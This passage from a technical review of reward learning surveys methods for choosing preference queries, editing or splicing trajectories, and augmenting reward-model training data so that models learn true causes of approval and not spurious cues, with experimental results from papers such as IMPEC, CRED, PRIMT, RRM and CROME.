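However, the rule that Oh and colleagues tested is quite different from information gain. It picks prompts on which the policy's answers are unpredictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The current model already ranks those pairs confidently, whereas information gain favours pairs that plausible reward functions rank differently. All the options also came from the current policy, so the comparisons could not include combinations of features that the policy never produced.

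### Sorting runs in a grid world

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark for testing whether better questions prevent a reward model from learning the wrong cue. In each of its six tasks, an agent moves around a small grid.

In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stands still. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water is a reliable sign that the agent has arrived. A reward model that rewards calm water would give a high score to an agent that stood still anywhere. The other three tasks use position or colour as the cue. During training, the goal is usually in one particular place, the correct door is usually in the upper wall, or the key to pick up is usually yellow.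 These patterns disappear in testing.

Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), chooses runs to sort instead of isolated pairs:

1. Train a Bayesian neural network on some random comparisons. This kind of network has a probability distribution over its weights, so drawing weights from it gives rival reward functions.
2. Find the run whose place in a sorted list would provide the most information about the weights.
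3. Find its place by comparing it with runs already in the list. The network's own prediction narrows the search, and runs of equal quality share a place.
4. Infer how the new run compares with all the others in the list, add these comparisons to the training data, and retrain.

A ranked list holds at most 30 runs, so the judge can find a new run's place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about five questions. That place then gives up to 30 comparisons, of which the judge has made only about five.

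Chen and colleagues gave every method the same number of questions, 300 for the four easier tasks and 600 for the other two. IMPEC used at least half of its questions on random pairs and the rest on sorting. A simulated judge answered the questions with little noise. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the final policy's true return over five runs.

| Task | Random pairs | Information gain on pairs | Volume removal | IMPEC |
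|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (water) | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 14.66 ± 8.41 | 18.13 ± 2.15 |
| Dynamic Obstacles (water) | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 4.06 ± 6.03 | 11.78 ± 2.82 |
| Lava (water) | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 9.75 ± 9.39 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 4.66 ± 2.53 | 7.21 ± 2.20 |
| Fetch (colour) | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 10.80 ± 1.51 | 11.52 ± 1.17 |
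| Go to Door (position) | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.68 ± 0.71 | 1.67 ± 0.53 |

IMPEC had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but five runs are too few to be confident about most of the differences. Its advantage over random pairs was significant at the conventional 0.05 level only on Lava-Position (p = 0.01). On Lava, the p-value was 0.08. Ordinary information gain did worse on average than random pairs on four tasks, but did not differ significantly from them on any task.

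This may be because information gain depends on disagreement between the sampled reward functions. If they all rely on calm water, they predict the same answers to the comparisons that would expose the mistake, so the formula gives those comparisons a low value.

The large standard deviations mostly reflect how often a method learned the wrong goal. In a further experiment, repeated 25 times per method, IMPEC failed twice, while random pairs and ordinary information gain each failed six times. IMPEC failed three times without the inferred comparisons and four times when it chose runs at random, so no single component explains the improvement. The largest of these differences, between two and six failures, had a p-value of 0.08.

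More random comparisons also helped, and with 1,500 of them the results became about as consistent as IMPEC's. That is five times the 300 questions IMPEC asked in total, though Chen and colleagues call it ten times IMPEC's data, counting only its 150 initial pairs. Extra data can help because some recorded runs break the link between calm water and reaching the goal, for instance when an obstacle stops the agent away from the goal. IMPEC only sorts existing runs, so if every run with calm water ended at the goal, even a perfectly sorted list would not separate the two.

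### Changing the scene as well as the options

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by generating new trajectories in new surroundings. The method describes each trajectory by a short list of features and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. It draws many possible sets of weights from the current belief and keeps a few that differ widely. For each set it keeps, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those weights were true. Finally, it selects the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.

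An outer search changes the surroundings to make this pair more informative. In one task, a robot travels through a town to deliver food. If the shortest route is all asphalt, a person who chooses it may like short routes or may like asphalt. The search can intervene on the surface by turning some of the route's streets to grass, which leaves the length unchanged. The two trajectories in a question may still differ in several ways, since each is the best plan under a different set of weights.

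Tung and colleagues first tested CRED on ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They measured how closely the learned reward correlated with the true one over a grid of feature values. CRED's correlation reached 0.998 when landing a spacecraft, 0.979 when moving a cup across a cluttered table and 0.906 in the delivery task. A method that kept generating trajectories from its average belief levelled off at around 0.6. Removing either the rival rewards or the search over surroundings made learning slower or less accurate.

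They then recruited 25 people, who answered six questions per task. The table gives the median correlation with the true reward.

| | Table | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories from the average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All these differences in CRED's favour were significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. People also found CRED's questions easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for random trajectories. But the researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. The study shows that people could recognise a given preference in the options and that CRED could recover it. People with preferences of their own might care about something missing from the feature list.

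### Questions about what demonstrations left open

People often teach a robot by demonstration before answering any comparisons, and they may attend to some aspects of the task more than others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) directs comparisons at the aspects that the demonstrations left unclear. In one task, a robot arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person. Demonstrators might consistently avoid the laptop but pay little attention to the person, and an apple on the table might be irrelevant.

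Standard active learning would start from whatever belief the demonstrations suggest, including accidental conclusions about the person and the apple. Merker and colleagues replace it with

belief in weights w ∝ exp( −½ (w − μ)ᵀ Λ (w − μ) )

where μ holds the expected weights and Λ determines how firmly the belief holds to them. For features that the demonstrations taught well, μ and Λ come from the demonstrations. For neglected features, Λ is zero, so the belief has no view about their weights. For irrelevant ones, μ is zero and Λ is positive, which keeps the weights near zero. Information gain then favours comparisons about the neglected features, because most of the uncertainty is there.

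The method sorts features into these groups by checking how they vary across the demonstrations and asking a language model which are irrelevant. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the learner is unlikely to ask about it. The method can also mistake a well-taught feature for a neglected one, in which case it discards what the demonstrations showed about that feature.

In simulation, the new starting belief improved the true reward of the selected trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The biggest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. The learner selected its comparisons from a bank of 50,000 trajectories, which the researchers had made by randomly distorting simple paths. This bank was probably more varied than a set of recordings of competent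 behaviour would be.

The researchers also tested an explanation. Before the questions, they told people which feature the robot was uncertain about and asked them to concentrate on it. Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without the new belief and the explanation. The new belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanation also made the questions easier, but people did not significantly prefer having it. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

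The simulations showed this problem too. When only one feature was neglected, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the rest. Explanations also make it harder to find the causes of approval, because someone told to concentrate on length may respond to it more than they otherwise would. The experiment could then overestimate length's effect on ordinary judgements.

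As in the CRED study, the researchers gave participants the objectives. The researchers also gave the learner the correct grouping of features, so the study with people did not test whether the method can find neglected features on its own.

### Asking for the reason

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, but the reason for it can provide much more. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two options they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The researchers assumed that any feature a person did not mention was irrelevant to that comparison, and made new training comparisons by swapping that feature's values between the options.

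Suppose a person prefers a long correct answer to a short wrong one "because it is correct". Swapping the lengths gives a new comparison in which the short correct answer beats the long wrong one. This is the most informative comparison in the earlier table, and nobody had to judge it. If the answers differ in six features and the person mentions only one, swapping different combinations of the other five gives 31 new comparisons.

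Peng and colleagues tested this with 36 people, who chose between mushrooms with six features such as colour, smell and weight. Each person answered 30 questions. Reward models learned faster from the combined feedback than from choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered. Judging every feature took people significantly longer and frustrated them more. Asking people to also describe the important features did not significantly increase time or frustration compared with choices alone, but 12 people per group were too few to reliably detect a moderate increase.

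*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* presents a method, ReCouPLe, that needs no list of features. A language model turns the stated reason into a list of numbers ψ and the description of the task into another, θ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a list φ of the same length, and its reward is the dot product φ · θ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

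φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

φ∥ and φ⊥ each contribute a share of the reward. One term in the training loss requires the φ∥ share to predict the person's choice. Another penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories' φ⊥ shares, so that features unrelated to the reason cannot explain the choice. A third limits how much of the total reward can come from φ∥, because the rest of the task still matters.

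For example, suppose ψ = (1, 0) represents size, θ = (1, 1), and a network represents a large red cube as φ = (2, 3) and a small blue one as φ = (1, 1). The large cube scores 3 points higher, but only 1 of those points comes from size, the stated reason. The second term adds a penalty of 2² = 4 for the other 2 points, which pushes the network to stop using colour.

The main experiments used simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model preferred the correct trajectory. The table shows results for reward models trained on two tasks together.

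| Task and input | No reasons | Reasons as an extra prediction target | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, numerical state | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Place, numerical state | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Pick, camera images | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Push, camera images | 67.3% | 81.3% | 98.7% |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the reward model relied mainly on colour. Training the model to predict which trajectory better fits the reason helped much less than the split did. Without the penalty on φ⊥, ReCouPLe's average accuracy on swapped colours in the numerical tasks fell from 87.2% to 72.6%.

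ReCouPLe remained useful when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, with 78.3% accuracy on the numerical version of Pick. It also worked with 16 different wordings of the reason. A version that allows some difference in φ⊥ did better in tasks where reasons varied between comparisons. But the researchers generated all the preferences and reasons by computer, and for the cubes the reason was always true and always the same.

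### Do stated reasons match causes?

Both methods assume that people know why they chose an option and report it accurately. Peng and colleagues did not test this assumption, because they gave participants a formula for scoring mushrooms. Participants who said that colour mattered were getting that from the formula. The flight-booking experiment in the same paper used descriptions written by real people, but these people were also describing preferences that researchers had given them.

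In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the reasons people gave for their choices matched their perceptions. This does not show that the reported quality caused the choice, because the reasons and the perceptions were both self-reported, and people sometimes misreport why they chose something.

Swapping features makes the reward model worse at predicting approval if the person's stated reason is wrong. Suppose that someone's true weights on correctness and length are (1, 1), but they always say that they chose an answer because it was correct. The new comparisons all favour short correct answers over long wrong ones, although this person would choose each equally often. The reward model would then learn what the person says matters and miss the effect of length on their approval. Some developers might prefer that result.

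Developers could check the inferred comparisons by asking people to judge a sample of them. People should choose the short correct answer about 88% of the time if correctness is the only cause, but only about half the time if length matters as much. Around 11 judgements would distinguish the two cases, so auditing the most common reasons would take little work.

### Noise, changing preferences and strange options

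Active learning uses earlier answers to choose later questions, so misleading answers can hurt it more than they hurt random selection. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. When preferences changed partway through a session, a Bayesian method similar to information gain recovered quickly if there were five features. With ten features and a large or late change, it often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

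The advantage also shrank or disappeared when the learner assumed the wrong kind of reward function. In one test, the simulated people followed if-then rules while the learner fitted a weighted sum. In another, they used features unavailable to the learner, as people judging text almost certainly would.

The effect of noise depended on its source. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when people made mistakes mainly on close calls. When people's weights varied from question to question, the method was better than random selection only if the variation was small. Keswani and colleagues cite a study of kidney allocation in which people answered the same questions on several days. On some questions, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's own usual choice.

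Such noise would be a serious problem for a sorted list. If placing a run takes five answers and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time, or 37% if the chance of error is 18%. Misordering two nearly equal runs does little harm, but an early mistake between very different runs can produce many false comparisons. Using random pairs for some of the comparisons, as IMPEC does, at least limits how much of the data depends on the list.

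The number of questions needed depends heavily on what information the learner starts with. CRED needed only six per task because it started with a short, correct list of features and had to learn only their weights. IMPEC's network had to learn which parts of its input mattered, and used 300 to 600 questions in a toy world. A reward model for text is more like IMPEC's network, but with many more possible features.

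The most informative options may also look strange. In the simulated delivery task, random trajectories in random surroundings were competitive with CRED, partly because they did not have to reach the destination and so covered more combinations of features, but people found them harder to judge. Merker and colleagues showed their trajectories in simulation because a real robot could not safely carry out arbitrary movements. Filtering out dangerous options instead would remove the bad examples, and a reward model trained without them tends to score bad behaviour too highly. For text, no simulator can change one property of an answer and leave the others alone, so informative comparisons depend on how precisely someone can edit the answers.

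## How can a trajectory be edited to change one feature?

An editor can replace one sentence of an answer and leave the others exactly as they were. The rewrite may change more than the editor intended, but the result is still a text that somebody could have written. A trajectory is harder to edit, because each state follows from the one before it:

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t, chance)

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and f is the physics of the robot's surroundings. If a robot grips a cup too high at step 10, the cup hangs differently at step 11, and every later step may differ too. An editor who changes step 10 but keeps the rest of the recording may create a sequence of states that no robot could go through.

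Even deleting a useless step can make a task fail. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The trip to the bathroom and the return are both pointless. But if only the return is deleted, the agent is still in the bathroom when it tries to take the clothes, so it fails and the return looks necessary. To avoid this mistake, Wen and colleagues delete a step together with its dependent steps, which are the later actions that become impossible without it, and then run what remains. If the task still succeeds, they count all the deleted steps as redundant.

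### Changing the start or one action

The surest way to get a trajectory that could actually happen is to change the starting state or an action partway through, then let a simulator or a real robot produce the rest. Pfrommer and colleagues changed the starting state in their work on imitation learning. Tung and colleagues plan whole new trajectories instead of editing existing ones.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, describe a careful way to change one action. They use it to find out why language-model agents fail at simulated office work:

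1. Replay the recorded actions up to the chosen step, and check that every observation matches the recording.
2. Carry out a different action at that step.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own, five times.
4. Repeat the procedure with the original action, as a placebo.

The effect of the new action is its success rate minus the placebo's. Without the placebo, the new action would get credit for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway. *ReplayRCA* measures task success, but the same procedure could produce pairs of trajectories for people to compare.

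These replays measure a total effect, because everything after the changed action can change too. In a medical example from *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), a different treatment decision affects the outcome through the patient's condition and all later decisions by a clinician and an AI system. If people prefer one of two replayed trajectories, the changed action caused the preference, but they may be responding to any of its consequences.

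Chance can also make an irrelevant step look like the cause of a failure, a problem Shah (2026) analyses in *Causal Agent Replay*. Suppose an agent gets one decisive step wrong 30% of the time, and did so in the recorded run. Redrawing any earlier step and continuing will lead to success 70% of the time, even if that step is irrelevant, because the agent gets another try at the decisive one. Redrawing a later step never helps. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step that clearly changes the outcome when redrawn. Holding the later random choices fixed would isolate a step's direct effect, but this is difficult once the new run has diverged from the recorded one.

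A single replay is weak evidence that an edit changed the outcome. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a programming agent makes a typing error in a message at turn 6 and fails a test. A second run from the same point has the right wording and passes. Here the cause is easy to see by reading the code, but with a less obvious edit, one success could also come from a lucky choice later in the run.

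### Splicing two trajectories

If two things in a scene do not affect each other, an editor can combine the first from one recording with the second from another. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) developed this idea in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. One of their examples is a robot with two arms. The arms can collide, so a complete causal diagram needs arrows between them. But most of the time they are too far apart to touch, and an editor can then combine the left arm's movement from one recording with the right arm's movement from another.

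The method accepts a splice only if the parts are independent in the first recording, in the second, and in the combination. In billiards, for example, it rejects a ball taken from a moment when that ball was hitting another, and it rejects a combination that would put two balls in contact. The same physical rules must also apply in both recordings, so a slide across an icy floor cannot be spliced into a recording of a room with a dry floor.

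With n recorded steps and m independent parts, there are up to nᵐ combinations, so 1,000 recorded steps of two arms could give a million. Pitis and colleagues tested whether the extra data helped to train policies. In a version of the game Pong with 25,000 recorded steps, adding an equal amount of spliced data raised the success rate from 13.2% to 43.8%, while adding data from a learned simulator raised it only to 18.5%. With 250,000 recorded steps, splicing raised the success rate from 78.2% to 85.0%, so it helped more when data were scarce.

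In the Pong experiment, a neural network had to learn which parts were independent. In another task, where the policy moved bouncing objects to targets, a correct list of the independent parts worked better than a learned one. In a third task, which involved sliding pucks, the researchers assumed that objects more than 10 centimetres apart were independent.

These experiments were about control, and a given or learned reward function scored the spliced steps. Training a reward model on spliced trajectories would require people to judge them, since their preference for one recording doesn't show how much they would like half of it combined with half of another. Splicing also cannot separate features that interact physically. While a robot carries a cup of coffee, splicing could change what is happening across the room, but it could not combine the arm's movement from one recording with the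 coffee's movement from another.

### A robot hands over a cup

Suppose a robot carries an open cup of coffee one metre to a person. Some recorded handovers take two seconds and spill nothing, while the others take one second and spill. People prefer the slow ones, perhaps because they dislike spills, an arm coming at them quickly, or both.

To cover a distance d in time T with the lowest possible peak acceleration, the robot speeds up steadily for the first half and slows down steadily for the second. The acceleration is then

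a = 4d / T²

which is 1 m/s² for the slow handover and 4 m/s² for the fast one. Ignoring sloshing, the coffee climbs the wall of a cup with radius R by about R·a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². For a radius of 4 centimetres, it climbs 0.4 centimetres in the slow handover and 1.6 in the fast one. If the coffee starts 1 centimetre below the rim, only the fast handover spills.

| Edit | Result | Possible? |
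|---|---|---|
| Start both handovers with the coffee 2 cm below the rim | Fast and slow, neither spills | Yes |
| Tip the wrist briefly during the slow handover | Slow, spills | Yes |
| Tilt the cup by up to 22° to follow the acceleration | Fast, does not spill | Yes, but the cup moves differently |
| Remove the spill and keep the upright cup, the coffee level and the one-second duration | Fast, does not spill | No |
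| Change the speed at one step and keep every later position | Different speed, same path afterwards | No, unless the robot makes up the distance |
| Change the average speed but neither distance nor duration | Different speed, same duration | No |

The first edit gives the cleanest test of speed. Both cups hold the same amount of coffee, so if people care only about spills, each handover should win about half of the comparisons. The second edit tests spilling while keeping the speed the same, although people may also notice the clumsy wrist movement. Tilting the cup avoids a spill, but the tilt is itself a feature that people might like or dislike.

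The fourth edit is impossible because any one-second movement along the same line must reach an acceleration of at least 4 m/s². Someone could still delete the spill from the recorded numbers and score the result with a reward model, but no policy could produce that behaviour with that cup.

The last edit fails because distance equals average speed multiplied by duration, so none of the three can change alone. If the robot starts two metres away and takes two seconds, it matches the average speed of the fast handover and the duration of the slow one, but it travels farther. Experiments at several distances could show which combinations people like, but no single pair of trajectories can isolate speed from both distance and duration.

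### Edits written by a language model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, have a language model write the edits directly into the recorded states and actions. Models also replace the human judges. One reads the trajectories as lists of numbers, another looks at selected images, and a program combines their verdicts into a preference. When the preference is clear, the method works as follows:

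1. The language model picks out the steps that made the preferred trajectory better.
2. It changes one of them slightly to make the trajectory worse, and may smooth two or three steps on either side. The rest stays the same.
3. A filter discards edits that move too far from the original numbers.
4. The language model compares the two versions. The pair goes into the training data only if the model prefers the original.

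In one edited trajectory, the robot holds a cube for longer before releasing it over the target. In another, it pauses briefly before grasping the cube. Each preferred trajectory can have up to five edited versions.

The reward model trains on each pair as an ordinary comparison that the original won. An extra loss is added, with a weight λ:

extra loss = Σ over edited steps log(1 + e^(r(edited) − r(original))) + Σ over other steps (r(original) − r(edited))²

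At an edited step, the loss is 0.69 if the two versions score the same and 0.47 if the original scores 0.5 higher, so minimising it pushes the original's score above the edited version's. The second sum penalises differences in score at every other step.

In the ordinary comparison, only the changed steps can already explain the preference, because a trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' scores and identical steps cancel out. The second sum is also zero wherever the steps are identical, so it can matter only where smoothing changed a step that the program does not count as edited. The first sum adds more, because it favours a higher score for the preferred version at every edited step, not just in total.

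Neither the filter nor the language model's judgment guarantees that the edited trajectory is physically possible. For example, a hesitation added before a grasp should delay every later step. If those steps keep their recorded times, the robot has to catch up within a few smoothed steps.

The final check also discards useful evidence. It keeps only edits that make the trajectory worse, but an edit that leaves the preference unchanged suggests that the edited feature is not a cause. However, making a good trajectory worse is easier than improving a bad one. An earlier method, RL-SaLLM-F, asked a language model to improve unclear trajectories and assumed that the model had succeeded. The method learned slowly at first on the more complex manipulation tasks, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to that assumption.

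The researchers tested PRIMT on eight simulated tasks, two that involved balancing or walking and six that involved handling objects, such as opening a door, stacking cubes and inserting a peg. PRIMT did better than the other methods that used models as judges. It came close to a method whose labels came from the true reward, and beat it on two tasks. When the researchers removed the edited trajectories on two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object, final performance fell significantly on both.

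They also compared the learned rewards with the true ones at each step. The table gives R² for five of the tasks. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

| Task | PRIMT | Edits without the extra loss | No edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
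| Stacking cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

The edits and the extra loss together improved the match on all five tasks. The edits alone made it worse on two of them, so much of the benefit seems to depend on how the reward model uses the pairs.

This is good evidence that edited trajectories help a reward model identify which steps matter. It is weaker evidence about spurious features, because the researchers did not introduce a misleading correlation and then remove it. People also did not judge the edits, so the reward model learns what a language model treats as worse. A person might not mind a brief hesitation, or might find it reassuring when a robot is about to hand over hot coffee.

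On a real robot arm, policies trained with PRIMT in simulation lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6 of 10. Policies trained with an alternative that used only language models as judges lifted the block in 4 trials and stacked one in 2. These trials tested the complete system, so they do not show how much the edits contributed.

### Using alternative segments to explain a learned reward

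Trajectory edits can also help inspect a finished reward model. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take a segment of a trajectory and generate an alternative that starts in the same state but continues with different actions. They show both segments with the average reward the learned function gives each. Since the simulator carries out the alternative actions, the new segment is always possible.

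They score each pair on six criteria and add the scores up with adjustable weights:

- The two segments receive very different rewards.
- Their states and actions are otherwise similar.
- The pair differs from the pairs already shown.
- The segments start where the policy strongly favours some actions over others.
- The alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, and so is something a trained policy might plausibly do.
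- Both segments are short.

The first two criteria pull against each other, because longer and less similar segments tend to differ more in reward.

One algorithm builds alternative trajectories by searching through possible actions and simulating where they lead. A simpler one departs from the original for three steps and then follows the trained policy. The researchers compared both with random actions in a small grid world, where an agent rescues seven people from a burning building and can use a fire extinguisher. The reward function had been learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations.

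| | Search | Depart and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Average length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |

Wehner and colleagues measured how informative the explanations were by training a neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in for a human reader. The network received 46 features of each segment, such as the distance to the nearest person in danger, and predicted the reward of new segments. It learned most from the search algorithm's explanations and least from the random ones, but the average correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards never exceeded about 0.60, which corresponds to explaining about 36% of the variation in rewards. A simpler linear model reached correlations of only 0.1 to 0.4, and learned more from the depart-and-continue explanations than from the search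 algorithm's.

The network may have missed the rest because the 46 features left out relevant details, or because the learned reward was noisy and often differed between similar situations. The segments also differ in more than one feature. An agent that turns left instead of right may get closer to a person and a wall but farther from the extinguisher, and a single pair does not show which of these differences changed the reward.

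The method tests the learned reward function rather than a person, because the function supplies both rewards in each pair. If the reward falls whenever the agent leaves the extinguisher, the extinguisher may be a cause of the score, but people might not care about it. The study also did not have people read its explanations. Researchers could check the rewards against human approval by asking people to choose between the same two segments, as in the audits of language reward models.

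## How are edited answers used to train reward models?

Researchers can use edited answers to train a reward model as well as to test it. In a sensitivity pair, the answers differ in a cause of approval, such as correctness, and one is labeled the winner. In an invariance pair, the answers differ only in spurious features, such as length, and the pair is labeled a tie.

If d is the difference between the two scores, a pair with a winner adds the usual −log σ(d) to the loss. A tie counts as if each answer had won half of the time:

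tie loss = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal.

In the two-feature example, the recorded comparisons fix only the sum of the correctness weight a and the length weight b, at a + b = 2. A developer could add two more pairs. In the sensitivity pair, a long correct answer beats a long wrong one, and their scores differ by a. In the other pair, a long and a short answer are both correct and labeled a tie, and their scores differ by b.

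| Weights (a, b) | Loss on the sensitivity pair | Loss on the tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| (1, 1) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| (0, 2) | 0.69 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| (5, −3) | 0.01 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

Without the tie, training could produce a reward model that penalizes length. Raising a always lowers the loss on the sensitivity pair, and b then has to fall to keep the sum at 2. With both pairs, (2, 0) has the lowest loss of the four, and the best possible weights are about (2.35, −0.35). A slight penalty on length remains because the correct answer always wins the sensitivity pair, whereas people in this example choose it 88% of the time.

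### Moving answers between prompts

Some useful pairs require no editing. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, made new pairs by moving answers from one prompt to another. For each prompt, they drew two other examples at random from the dataset. That gave them six answers, two written for the prompt and four written for something else, and so 15 possible pairs. One is the original comparison. A simple rule labels the other 14:

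- If only one answer was written for the prompt, it wins (eight pairs).
- If neither was, the pair is a tie (six pairs).

The rule assumes that even the answer that lost the original comparison is an acceptable reply to its own prompt.

In the original data, about 60% of winners were longer than the losers. In the new pairs, many losers are off-topic answers that won their own comparisons, so length, bold text and stock phrases appear about as often in losers as in winners. The method balances such features without anyone having to list them.

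The researchers started from 700,000 comparisons and trained an ordinary reward model. They used this model to discard new pairs it already predicted well, then trained a second reward model on the 2.4 million pairs that remained. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2% overall. It rose by 14.0 points on difficult chat questions and 5.4 on safety, but fell by 4.0 on reasoning.

They also planted a spurious feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data, then trained both kinds of reward model again. Next, they added the phrase to some candidate answers at random and used each reward model to select the best candidate. The ordinary reward model selected answers with the phrase more often than the one trained on the extra pairs did.

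### Editing answers along named attributes

Re-paired answers show a reward model that relevance matters, but say little about what makes one relevant answer better than another. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, address this with a method called CROME:

1. **Name the attributes.** A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question and two answers and lists five attributes that should determine which is better. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
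2. **Edit the answers.** The same model rewrites the losing answer to improve one attribute at a time, and rewrites the winning answer to make one attribute worse. In the version with degraded accuracy, greenhouse gases warm the planet because they "make the sky brighter". Each improved version beats its original, and each degraded version loses to it.
3. **Check the edits.** The model compares each edit with the original and rejects it if the attribute barely changed or if other attributes changed too. In the global warming example, it rejected the attempt to make the losing answer more concise.
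4. **Make ties.** A program takes pairs of answers, both original and edited, and places them under an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the label is a tie.
5. **Filter the pairs.** A reward model trained on the original data predicts each label. The program keeps a pair only if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label, which is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. It would drop a sensitivity pair predicted at 85%, for example, and keep one predicted at 60%.
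6. **Train on everything.** The final reward model minimises

Loss(θ) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) − (λ/2) Σ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

The first sum covers the original comparisons and the sensitivity pairs, and the second covers the ties. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. The paper's formula has an extra minus sign before the tie term. This is evidently a misprint, since it would favour giving tied answers different scores.

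The original dataset had about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Adding the edits and ties enlarged it to 21 times its original size, and filtering then reduced it to about 3.5 times the original size.

The ties include edited answers because an edit can change more than one feature. For instance, an edit that makes an answer more accurate may also make it longer. When the answers are paired with an unrelated question, their accuracy is irrelevant, so the tie discourages the reward model from rewarding the extra length.

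The table compares CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, all trained from the same 9-billion-parameter language model. These reward models take both answers together as input and predict which is better, instead of scoring each answer separately.

| Accuracy | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
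| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench, right answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback comparisons | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

CROME scored 5.3 points higher than RRM on average and 12.4 points higher on safety. Its safety gain over the ordinary reward model was smaller, at 9.7 points, because RRM did worse than the ordinary model on safety. When the researchers trained reward models that score each answer separately with the Bradley–Terry formula, CROME's average advantage over RRM shrank to 2.0 points, and it scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on difficult chat questions.

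reWordBench tests robustness by altering the RewardBench texts in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or putting spaces around punctuation. CROME beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its average advantage was 8 points for the reward models in the table, but only 3 to 5 points for similar ones built from two smaller language models.

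Developers could easily overlook this improvement because CROME was slightly less accurate than the other two on held-out comparisons from the training dataset (last row of the table).

More data alone does not seem to explain the gains. Giving RRM 50% more comparisons left its RewardBench accuracy at about 82.5%. The choice of attributes also mattered. Performance fell significantly in a control experiment that used emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice as the attributes.

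### Do ties under unrelated questions work?

A reward model can fit every tie under an unrelated question and still reward length. It could give all off-topic answers the same low score, and score on-topic answers by correctness plus length. The ties would then do nothing to determine the weights on correctness and length for on-topic answers. This behavior is compatible with Srivastava and colleagues' explanation that the reward model should learn to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant.

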